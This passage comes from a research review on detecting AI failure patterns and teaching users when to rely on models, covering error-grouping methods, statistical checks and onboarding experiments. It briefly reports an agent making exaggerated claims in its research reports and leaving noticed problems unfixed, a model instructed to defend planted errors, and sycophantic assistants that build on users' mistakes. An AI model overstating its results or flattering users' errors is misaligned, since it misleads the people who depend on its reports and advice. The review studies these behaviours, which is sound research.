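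The researchers also simulated programs and people with known weaknesses, such as a program that does badly on highways, and checked whether the methods found them. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17 and Domino between 0.04 and 0.11. So the regions can reduce mistakes on average even when their boundaries are mostly wrong, but wrong boundaries are a problem if people have to apply the description to new cases.

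A correct description of a failure pattern is also useless to users if they can't recognize the pattern before they know the answer. Mozannar and colleagues told users that the program was 62% accurate on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% accurate on pictures with none. To use those figures, users would need to know whether the picture contained a traffic light, which is the question they wanted the program to answer.

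Some newer methods also try to explain why a model fails. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first identify named concepts in a picture and then base their answer on those concepts. It separates groups of pictures where the model gets a concept wrong from groups where it gets every concept right but rarely saw them together in training. The winter cardinal could be such a combination. The method relies on a list of concepts, so it may miss gaps that involve a concept not on the list.

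### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and 45 of those errors fall in one group of 90 questions. The group's coverage, or its share of all errors, is 45/200, or 22.5%. Its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, is 45/45, or 1, compared with 200/800, or 0.25, for the whole test. The table compares this group with a narrower and a broader one.

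| Group | Questions | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 9 | 4.5% | 9 |
| Medium | 90 | 45 | 22.5% | 1 |
| Broad | 800 | 190 | 95% | 0.31 |

A warning about the narrow group would nearly always be right but would seldom apply. The broad group contains almost every error, but a warning about it would only tell people to be careful in general. The medium group is the best of the three to teach, though most errors fall outside it. Someone who stopped using the model for those 90 questions would still face 155 errors in the other 910, so the error rate would fall only from 20% to 17%. They would also lose 45 right answers.

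Stringham and colleagues count a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong on at least a third of the group's cases. They recommend a lower threshold where mistakes are dangerous or the model is very accurate. For example, if a model is right 99% of the time overall but only 90% of the time on one group, that group's error ratio is just 0.11, although errors there are ten times as common as they are overall.

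### Can software recover known patterns?

Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching people IntegrAI's rules did not help them answer MMLU questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why: whether GPT-3.5 had no patterns worth teaching or IntegrAI had failed to find them. They used two tests whose questions were already labeled, so they could work out the patterns in advance. These were the math and health parts of MMLU, sorted by subject, and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school math problems sorted by 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

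| Model and test | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU math | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns existed, but some were more useful than others. The five groups in MMLU math made up all of its subjects, so a single warning about math would do as well as five separate ones. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, one pattern was easy to remember but left nearly 89% of the errors unexplained. The researchers also set aside a MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier. That result could be the clearest failure pattern in the data, or it could mean that the questions or the scoring were faulty.

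They then gave the test results to four methods without the labels:

- **Direct prompting** shows GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common.
- **D5** shows a language model both wrongly and correctly answered questions and asks how they differ.
- **IntegrAI** looks for regions as described above, but here only for the model's errors.
- **Mapper Graphs** divides the questions into overlapping clusters and merges neighboring ones as long as this increases coverage multiplied by error ratio. GPT-4o then describes each merged cluster.

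Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A method's score is its highest rating for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns. Descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often lacked something important.

| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5, MMLU math | GPT-3.5, MMLU health |
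|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper Graphs | – | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

IntegrAI's best score in any version of the test was 3.25, for Claude 3 Opus on MathCAMPS. One of IntegrAI's descriptions for abstract algebra referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to almost any math question. A description from direct prompting mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why IntegrAI's rules had not helped people.

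The high scores for direct prompting and Mapper Graphs are less impressive than they look because every subject in MMLU math counted as a failure pattern. A method could do well by listing the questions' subjects, without distinguishing hard ones from easy ones. MathCAMPS is the better test because most of its standards did not count as failure patterns. No method reached 4 on it for any of the five models tested, and direct prompting scored between 2.86 and 3.92.

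Adding the tested model's written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. Where it hurt, the descriptions tended to mention how many steps a problem had or how complex it was, instead of the math involved.

The scores also rise when a method finds known patterns but don't fall when it reports false ones. A method that listed one real weakness and four false ones could get a perfect score, yet its users would needlessly avoid the system on four kinds of question. The researchers also told IntegrAI how many patterns to find, which a developer with a new system wouldn't know.

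### Patterns that arise by chance

Software that examines many possible patterns will find some that look convincing but arose by chance. If a developer tests 40 properties that have nothing to do with a model's errors, about two will pass the usual 5% test of significance.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a check called JANUS. The developer lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into two sets. On the first set, JANUS compares error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes and no labels at random to create "decoys" that cannot be real patterns. It estimates the share of false findings as

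(*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*

where *L* is the number of real properties, *K* the number of decoys, and *R* and *D* are how many real properties and decoys show a difference above a chosen size. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, 5 decoys above the threshold would mean that about 2 properties should get there by chance. If 4 properties did, about half would probably be false. JANUS picks a threshold where this estimate is at most 10%, then checks the surviving properties on the second set of questions.

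The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 160 questions about codes in linked tables. Some questions required the model to look up a project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 65% of these wrong, often by stopping partway, compared with 7.5% when one table gave the code directly. JANUS confirmed this pattern.

On two public benchmarks, none of the properties the researchers chose was confirmed. In one of these benchmarks, SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with many errors, still reported a group with a 93% error rate. The group consisted of questions that shared many words with a relatively short source text containing few names. On the same benchmark, the density of names showed a difference of 36 percentage points in the first set of questions but only 5 in the second.

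The benchmarks may still have contained patterns. Each audit had only 115 to 160 questions, and in simulations of that size JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to be confirmed about 80% of the time. Standard statistical corrections selected the same patterns and raised fewer false alarms, so developers can do without decoys. However, they need fresh questions to check a pattern, probably many more than 160.

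### Ability profiles

A developer can also describe what each task requires and how much of it the system can handle. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do this with ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding of other people's beliefs. A rating of 0 means the question does not require the ability, and 5 or more means it requires a great deal. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

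A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, scored 4.3 for natural sciences. Adding many difficult questions to the test would lower its accuracy but leave its ability at 4.3. By contrast, a failure pattern's coverage and error ratio both depend on the mixture of questions.

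Users can use a profile to reason about a new task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task needs 4. A user who knows this could look for a stronger model or make that part of the task easier.

Zhou and colleagues also trained software to predict a model's success on a question from the question's ratings. They tested it on 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the software gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task the software had not trained on and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves matched the software on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones. The software's predicted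 chances differed from the real success rates by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's article on the project, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This probably refers to the same comparison of pairs, for which the 2025 paper reports 88% for GPT-4o, and not to the share of correct predictions. The distinction matters because o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so software that always predicted success for o1 would be right just as often without identifying any of its limits.

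These results come from trained software, and the researchers did not test whether people could predict as well by looking at a profile. Few users could keep 18 abilities in mind or rate their own question on each scale. Software could compare the question with the profile and show only the result, such as "this question requires more knowledge of chemistry than the model has". The paper reports that six of the scales predict almost as well as all of them, which would make a profile easier to show.

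Ability profiles can cover tasks that nobody has tested, but they miss a model's peculiar weaknesses because the software treats questions with the same ratings alike. For example, counting the letters in a word is easy for people, so it would rate low on every scale, and a profile would probably predict success even for a model that gets it wrong. A failure pattern could describe that weakness in a few words.

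### Failures missing from the test data

To find failures that existing tests miss, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, have a language model write new questions. It can look for new topics or make small changes to a question that the tested model got wrong. To divide its effort, the search gives each earlier question a priority:

failures / *n* + β √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of new questions the search has already derived from that question, *N* is the number derived from the question one step earlier, and β sets how much the search favors unexplored areas. If β is 0.5 and *N* is 100, a question with 30 failures in 50 tries scores 0.75, and one with 1 failure in 4 tries scores 0.79. The search would pick the second question because it is less explored, although its failure rate so far is lower.

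The question writer uses web search and code to check the right answers. The method then groups the failures by kind of mistake as well as by topic. A language model describes each group using typical and borderline failures, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. This produced 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), compared with 2 from existing benchmarks, and 10 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), compared with 4.

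*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a question-writing model by rewarding it for finding weaknesses in models that answer questions about pictures. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best method without such training.

ProbeLLM's generated tests do not show how often users will run into a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got between 50% and 68% of the questions wrong, depending on the starting benchmark, because the search kept returning to areas where the model had failed. Developers would need a sample of users' real questions to measure what share of them a pattern covers. ProbeLLM also uses only questions with a verifiable answer, so it would not find weaknesses in advice or creative writing.

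### Errors that fit no pattern

Some errors have little in common with any others. The software that groups ProbeLLM's failures labels cases that fit no group as noise. Huang and colleagues report noise rates from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users who learned every pattern would still have to watch for errors that fit none of them, and they might become less careful on questions that match none of the warnings.

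Other apparent errors are faults in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and traced 63% of the cases they audited to errors in the benchmarks. This becomes more of a problem as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, so that a model loses a point for being right. These questions account for 9% of the apparent errors of a weak model that makes 200 real mistakes, but two thirds of those of a strong model that makes only 10. A program looking for patterns in the strong model's errors would mostly describe the faulty questions.

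### Patterns that expire with the next model

On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns worth teaching, but the newer GPT-4o had only one. Huang and colleagues found that, over several generations of GPT and Mistral models, failures became concentrated in fewer, narrower areas, such as the hyperfine splitting of energy levels in atoms. Some weaknesses carried over between versions in a changed form.

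The kind of mistake can also change. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Conceptual errors were the main problem for the weaker models but were uncommon among the stronger ones. A physicist who had learned to check for conceptual errors would be checking for the wrong thing in a newer model, where calculation mistakes might be a greater risk.

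Developers can compare models over time by sorting their errors into one fixed set of categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) provides a list of common error types based on 35 datasets. However, a new kind of failure may not fit any of the categories.

The most common failure patterns in AI agents concern how they work rather than which tasks they fail. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same 100 research tasks and listed each model's ten most frequent failures. Claude Sonnet 5 made exaggerated claims in 77 tasks. In 82, it had a failure labeled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which suggests it noticed a problem but didn't fix it. Patterns this common can help a researcher decide what to check in the agent's reports, starting with whether the results support the conclusions, but not which tasks to keep away from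 the agent.

Updating a list of failure patterns need not cost much. ProbeLLM's test questions cost less than 10 cents each when GPT-5.2 wrote them, so a thousand would cost under $100.

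## Does teaching people the failure patterns improve their decisions?

Teaching people where an AI system fails can improve their decisions, but the gains have been modest, and people didn't improve at all on some tasks. Developers can teach the failure patterns before people start work or show a warning whenever a case fits a pattern. Four experiments published between 2021 and 2025 tested these approaches. Two used simulated AIs, and the newest real model in the other two was GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete.

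Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often can't fix a model's weaknesses quickly, because retraining it to remove one fault can introduce others, and the training examples needed may be rare or expensive. Warning users about a weakness can help until it is fixed, and developers can rewrite the warnings when an update changes the model's weaknesses.

### Lessons people write for themselves

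*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from the theory that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar examples from their training and doing what worked in those cases. Under this theory, people fall back on old habits if no example is similar enough. The researchers wrote software to pick the examples that would most help someone who learns this way. In a test with small photographs, a simulated student who learned exactly this way went from 91.0% to 96.3% correct after four examples.

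Real people gained much less. In the experiment, 150 crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer any question for them. The questions covered 11 topics, such as soccer and films, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

Fifty of the workers first answered nine example questions. After each one, they learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw two related questions and words typical of the topic, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. Their lessons stayed on the screen during a 15-question test, on which the AI got 7 questions right.

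Another 50 people had no lessons but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one.

| | All taught | Taught, right lessons | Taught, wrong lessons | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
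| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

Overall, the taught and untaught groups did about equally well. Half of the taught group, 25 people, wrote lessons that correctly identified the AI's strong and weak topics, and they scored 9 points higher than the other half. In that other half, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The last 50 workers studied examples with words highlighted by LIME, and only 14 of them drew the right lessons.

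Most of the 9-point difference came from questions that people answered themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that a correct mental model helps. Someone who left questions to the AI at random would have scored about 47% on them, since the AI was right on 7 of 15. People with the right lessons scored 53.4%, although anyone who followed such lessons closely should have come near 100%. They seem to have known when the AI would be right but not to have acted on it much. They may also simply have been better readers, who worked out the lessons and answered more questions correctly.

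The choice of examples may also have limited how much people improved. In another simulation, students without lessons scored 16.7 percentage points below the best possible result. Thirty well-chosen examples cut this gap to 6.4 points, but only to 13.5 points when the software had no information about what the student was already good at. The software also lacked this information in the experiment with real people.

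### Warnings next to doubtful cases

Cabrera and colleagues wrote short descriptions of where a simulated AI failed, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They showed each description beside the cases it applied to, so participants didn't have to remember the failure patterns. They recruited 225 crowd workers and kept 209 after excluding 13 who failed an attention check and 3 with extremely low scores. Each person did one of three tasks, either alone, with the AI, or with the AI and the descriptions.

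| Task | Cases that carried a warning | Gain over working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points |
| Naming birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | About 8 points |
| Labeling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | None that was statistically significant |

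The gains are for people who had both the AI and the warnings, and they are the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate alone, so a weaker AI could do little to improve their accuracy. The effect of adding the warnings is the difference in overall accuracy between people who saw them and people who had only the AI, and that difference was not significant in any of the three tasks.

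In all three tasks, each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 cases without a warning, 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in the other. Its accuracy was therefore 73%, although the researchers had told participants it was 90%.

On the woodpeckers, people who had the AI but no warnings did worse than people working alone, because they followed the AI's mistakes. The warnings brought accuracy back up.

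Accuracy did not improve on the hotel reviews that had warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do with the information. Yet a review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every review with a warning would have got 7 of 10 right, while people working without AI were right on about 56% of all reviews. A warning that told people to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage.

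Much of the benefit came from the cases without warnings. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with the AI beat those without it by about 14 points, or by about 21 if they also saw warnings on other reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people see the AI as more reliable once they know where it makes errors. The result surprised them because they had expected the warnings to help mainly by exposing errors.

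If people take a missing warning to mean the AI is right, how useful that signal is depends on how many of the AI's errors the warnings cover. Here the warnings covered 7 of the AI's 8 errors, whereas the one pattern found for GPT-4o on school math problems covered only 11% of its errors.

People who saw the warnings and people who had only the AI did not differ significantly in how they rated the AI's helpfulness, their trust in it, or their willingness to use it again.

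### A card and a set of lessons

In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues combined written information about an AI with practice. In the main task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures with help from Faster R-CNN, a 2015 image-recognition model. The model gave an answer, a confidence score and a box around any light it detected. Before using it, participants received a "human-AI card".

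| Item on the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Average AI accuracy | 78% |
| Average human accuracy | 72% |
| Input | Blurry image |
| Output | Whether there is a traffic light, its location and a confidence score |
| Training data | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Training objective | Detect traffic lights and other objects |
| AI accuracy with more than 5 traffic lights | 90% |
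| AI accuracy with 1 to 4 traffic lights | 62% |
| AI accuracy with no traffic lights | 86% |
| AI accuracy with no cars | 83% |
| AI accuracy in daytime or overcast weather | 75% |
| AI accuracy with few pedestrians | 76% |

This card summarizes a competence limit compactly, but much of it is hard to use. Users would already need to know the answer to apply the figures for traffic lights, and the figures for weather and pedestrians are within three points of the average. Some entries may be due to chance, because the researchers listed every category that passed a significance test without correcting for the number they tested. Users also have to work out for themselves what training on two American regions implies for, say, a road in the Alps.

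People may not keep such figures in mind for long either. A 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, cited by Mozannar and colleagues, found that a model's stated accuracy strongly affects trust at first but much less once people have seen the model at work.

After the card came the lessons, one for each region that the IntegrAI algorithm had found. Each lesson had three steps:

1. The person judged a picture from the region, with the option of using the AI's answer.
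2. The person learned whether that judgment and the AI's answer were correct.
3. The person saw a description of the region, a recommendation to rely on the AI or ignore it, the accuracy of the AI and of people there, and a gallery of similar pictures.

At the end, people repeated the lessons they had got wrong. A separate feature, live recommendations, could show the advice for a region during the actual task whenever a picture fell in that region.

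The second task used exam questions from MMLU, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each person judged 20 pictures or answered 15 questions.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
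| Person with AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI without lessons. People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. This remains the best evidence that onboarding can help with a real AI system.

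It is much less clear that the failure patterns caused the improvement. Another group had simpler lessons, which used pictures chosen by the older program Domino and gave feedback but no descriptions or recommendations. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no lessons. The two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size, though Mozannar and colleagues take the simpler lessons' result as a sign that practice alone does not explain the improvement.

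Another reason for doubt is that some of the descriptions were vague. One region was described as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly any picture taken from a car. People may have learned more from practicing with the AI and seeing when it was right than from reading the descriptions.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and people who got live recommendations without lessons were less accurate, at 69.8%. The researchers call that drop weakly significant, but after their correction for multiple comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so it could easily be a fluke. People in this group also took six seconds longer per question. The recommendations plausibly did hurt, because advice to ignore GPT-3.5 left people to rely on their own knowledge, which was usually worse.

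Everyone in both tasks saw a card, so the study could not measure the card's own effect. This matters most for the exam questions, where the card listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, such as 86% in psychology and sociology, 43% in machine learning and 42% in global facts. Even the group without lessons had therefore read about many of the model's weaknesses. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which warned people without any lesson. The experiment therefore tested whether lessons help people who already have a card and these warnings, and it had too few participants to rule out a gain of about 4 points or a loss of about 5.

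### Knowing the AI is unreliable and having nothing better

A lesson can be correct, and people can believe it, without improving a single answer. Suppose a lesson leads people to stop using the AI on cases that fit a failure pattern and to answer those themselves. Their overall accuracy changes by

*c* × *s* × (*h* − *a*)

where *c* is the share of all cases that fit the pattern, *s* is the share of those on which people switch from the AI's answer to their own, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the person and of the AI on the cases they switch. If *h* is lower than *a*, the lesson does harm.

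GPT-3.5 answered 43% of machine learning questions correctly. The table is based on the assumptions that such questions make up 10% of an exam and that people switch on all of them.

| Person | Accuracy alone | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four answers | 25% | −1.8 points |
| Knows a little | 50% | +0.7 points |
| Specialist | 90% | +4.7 points |

The person who is guessing has no better answer available, so they should keep following an AI that is wrong more often than right, even though this looks like overreliance to an observer. Most of the crowd workers in the exam study were probably closer to the first two rows than to the third.

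The formula also suggests that teaching will be harder to justify by this measure as models improve. If a newer model were right on 85% of the cases in its weak area and a specialist on 95%, switching to the specialist on a tenth of all cases would raise overall accuracy by one point. An experiment like the one on traffic lights would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, instead of 50, to detect a gain that small.

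### Asking people to predict the model's errors

Stringham and colleagues argue that the exam study used the wrong measure, because accuracy can stay the same even when the teaching has worked. They propose measuring whether participants can anticipate the model's errors, which doesn't require participants to answer the questions.

In December 2025 they published a small test of this idea, using the same exam material, GPT-3.5 answers and automatically generated lessons. Twenty people recorded for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain. They then studied the lessons, practiced with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

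Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, an effect size researchers usually consider large. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with it gained 11. But some people were still right only a quarter of the time after the lessons, and the results varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
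|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Questions that fit no lesson | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People apparently applied some lessons too widely. They had learned that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and many seem to have assumed this included moral scenarios, where it does badly. They expected it to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterward. A lesson that the model struggles with calculations had the opposite effect on statistics and machine learning, making people distrust it on questions it could answer. A failure pattern therefore needs a clear boundary, and probably a few examples of similar-looking cases that the pattern doesn't cover.

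A larger problem is that the questions that fit no lesson may account for nearly all of the average improvement. The correct response to them was apparently to be uncertain, because no lesson applied, and no response counted as correct before the lessons. If 5 of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, the rise from 0% to 63% would add about 16 points to the average score, which is about as large as the whole improvement. Gains and losses on the other questions may therefore have nearly cancelled out.

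The design has other weaknesses. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because only two of the six crowd workers in a pilot seemed to understand the task. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the same questions twice. The study makes a good case that people can learn about a model in ways that team accuracy doesn't measure, but it is weak evidence of how much they learn.

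### Team accuracy or anticipation?

Each measure detects something the other misses. Patients and customers care about team accuracy, which also shows when people learn a lesson but do not use it. In Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment, for example, 25 people would have scored well on a test of anticipation because they could write down which topics the AI was good at, but they delegated questions to it only slightly better than chance.

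Team accuracy also depends on how well people do the task unaided, so bad lessons could seem to work with experts who would have caught the errors anyway, and good lessons could seem useless with beginners. Measuring whether people anticipate the AI's errors avoids this problem in principle. But Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would *use* the AI, so someone who expected an error but had no better option could reasonably answer yes and be marked wrong. Asking how likely the AI was to be right would have been a cleaner measure.

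A fairer test of decisions would give people a source of answers besides the AI and their own judgment. At work, someone who doubts an AI can often look up the answer, ask a colleague or try a stronger model. The assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin had a button for the correct answer, but none of the four teaching experiments offered an alternative like this. If the exam study had offered one, even the person who guesses at machine learning questions would have benefited from knowing that GPT-3.5 gets most of them wrong.

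The choice of participants affects both measures. Raees and Papangelis note that about a third of the experiments they reviewed simulated the AI, and that crowd workers may put in little effort and do not represent specialists. Whether a lesson about an AI's weak spots helps depends on how accurate the person is without the AI, and radiologists differ from crowd workers in that accuracy.

### Signs of overreliance during the work

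All these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so counting accepted and rejected answers no longer works well. For example, a user might correctly accept nine paragraphs of a report but miss a false figure in the tenth.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. They had 77 people use GPT-4, a 2023 model, to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the model to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting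 these errors in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the model.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers looked for groups that were associated with high or low overreliance, and they describe five patterns.

| Behavior | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
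|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Starting the task | No typical pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the model | Went back to it for each item in the ranking | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes in particular places |
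| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No typical pattern |

These are correlations, and some are nearly true by definition, since anyone who pastes a paragraph unedited will keep its errors. The groups were also small, with only nine people in the one for hesitation. The hesitation pattern may partly result from the setup, because a model instructed to defend its errors gives false reassurance to anyone who asks a follow-up question. The time limit also forced people to rely on the model.

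Still, such signs are more practical to measure than team accuracy or anticipation, because software can observe them while someone works and without knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues hope to use them to offer help only when a person seems to be relying too much on the model. Researchers could also record them in a trial to see whether onboarding changes how people read and edit. They might find, for instance, that people check the model's figures more often after a lesson, even if there are too few errors for their accuracy to change measurably.

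### Teaching habits instead of patterns

Two training studies from 2026 taught general habits for working with language models, an attractive approach because a list of failure patterns can become outdated with the next model. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for middle-school students, who then used a language model on a science task. Students in the control group struggled to choose good prompts and to challenge unsatisfactory answers. The workshop changed how students used the model, at least in the short term. The study recommends judging such training by students' behavior as well as their self-reports, which fits Cabrera and colleagues' finding that stated trust did not change.

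The other study examined sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training in prompt writing, which was either general or focused on sycophancy. People whose initial rankings were poor got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to build on their mistakes instead of correcting them.

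One card describing the traffic-light detector's failures can serve everyone, because the detector does equally well on a picture whoever is using it. A chatbot's failures are harder to describe on one card, because its accuracy depends partly on what the user has already told it. It may be least reliable for the people who know least and most need its help. A table of accuracy by subject would not reveal this, because benchmark questions do not normally include a user's mistaken opinion.

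Users can reduce this weakness, however. After the training, the assistant copied fewer of people's mistakes and its advice improved significantly, although some errors still carried over from their rankings. Koyuturk and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and better advice does not guarantee better final decisions. But even someone who knows nothing about the subject can easily apply the lesson by asking for the model's answer before giving their own.

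## What do warnings, published documentation and legal duties achieve?

Most chatbot users don't get lessons like those in the onboarding experiments. They get the same text as everyone else, which may be a line under the chat box, a document on the developer's website or, for some systems, instructions that the law requires the developer to supply. This text costs little to produce and can reach millions of people, but its writers don't know who will read it or what each reader will ask the chatbot.

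### What a standing notice leaves out

Popular chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath every conversation. The notice is true, but it accompanies every answer, so it can't help users tell which ones are wrong. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, an answer with the notice has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is the chatbot's overall error rate.

Now suppose the developers know of a weak area that accounts for 100 of the answers and 25 of the errors, and show a warning only on those answers. Answers with the warning are wrong 25% of the time, and answers without it are wrong about 2.8% of the time (25 of 900).

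Google's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its guidebook for designers, gives an example of a more specific warning. An imaginary app recommends running routes but has no data on street lights. The chapter advises designers to say so when people plan a run after 6 p.m., rather than just write "Be careful on your evening run." A runner who knows what data is missing can check whether the streets are lit. The message also appears only at the time of day when the gap matters.

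Warnings and documentation are harder to write for a general chatbot, because its developers can't list every gap in its knowledge and abilities, and the consequences of an error depend on what people ask. In one poll, 32% of US adults said they had used a tool such as ChatGPT for health information or advice in the past year.

### Warnings about health questions

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 US adults to test whether fuller warnings work better than the usual one-line warning. One group of 116 saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation in which it arose, and explained what was wrong with the AI's response.

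The researchers made four versions of the cards. Two used risks from a general list for language models, and two used risks from a list about using the models in public health. One version in each pair also included cards on how the models work, explaining, for example, that they generate text by probability and that their statements are hard to trace to a source.

Everyone then read the same five conversations about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee arthritis and healthy eating, with answers from GPT-5.2. Afterward they rated their trust in language models for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

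| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence in deciding |
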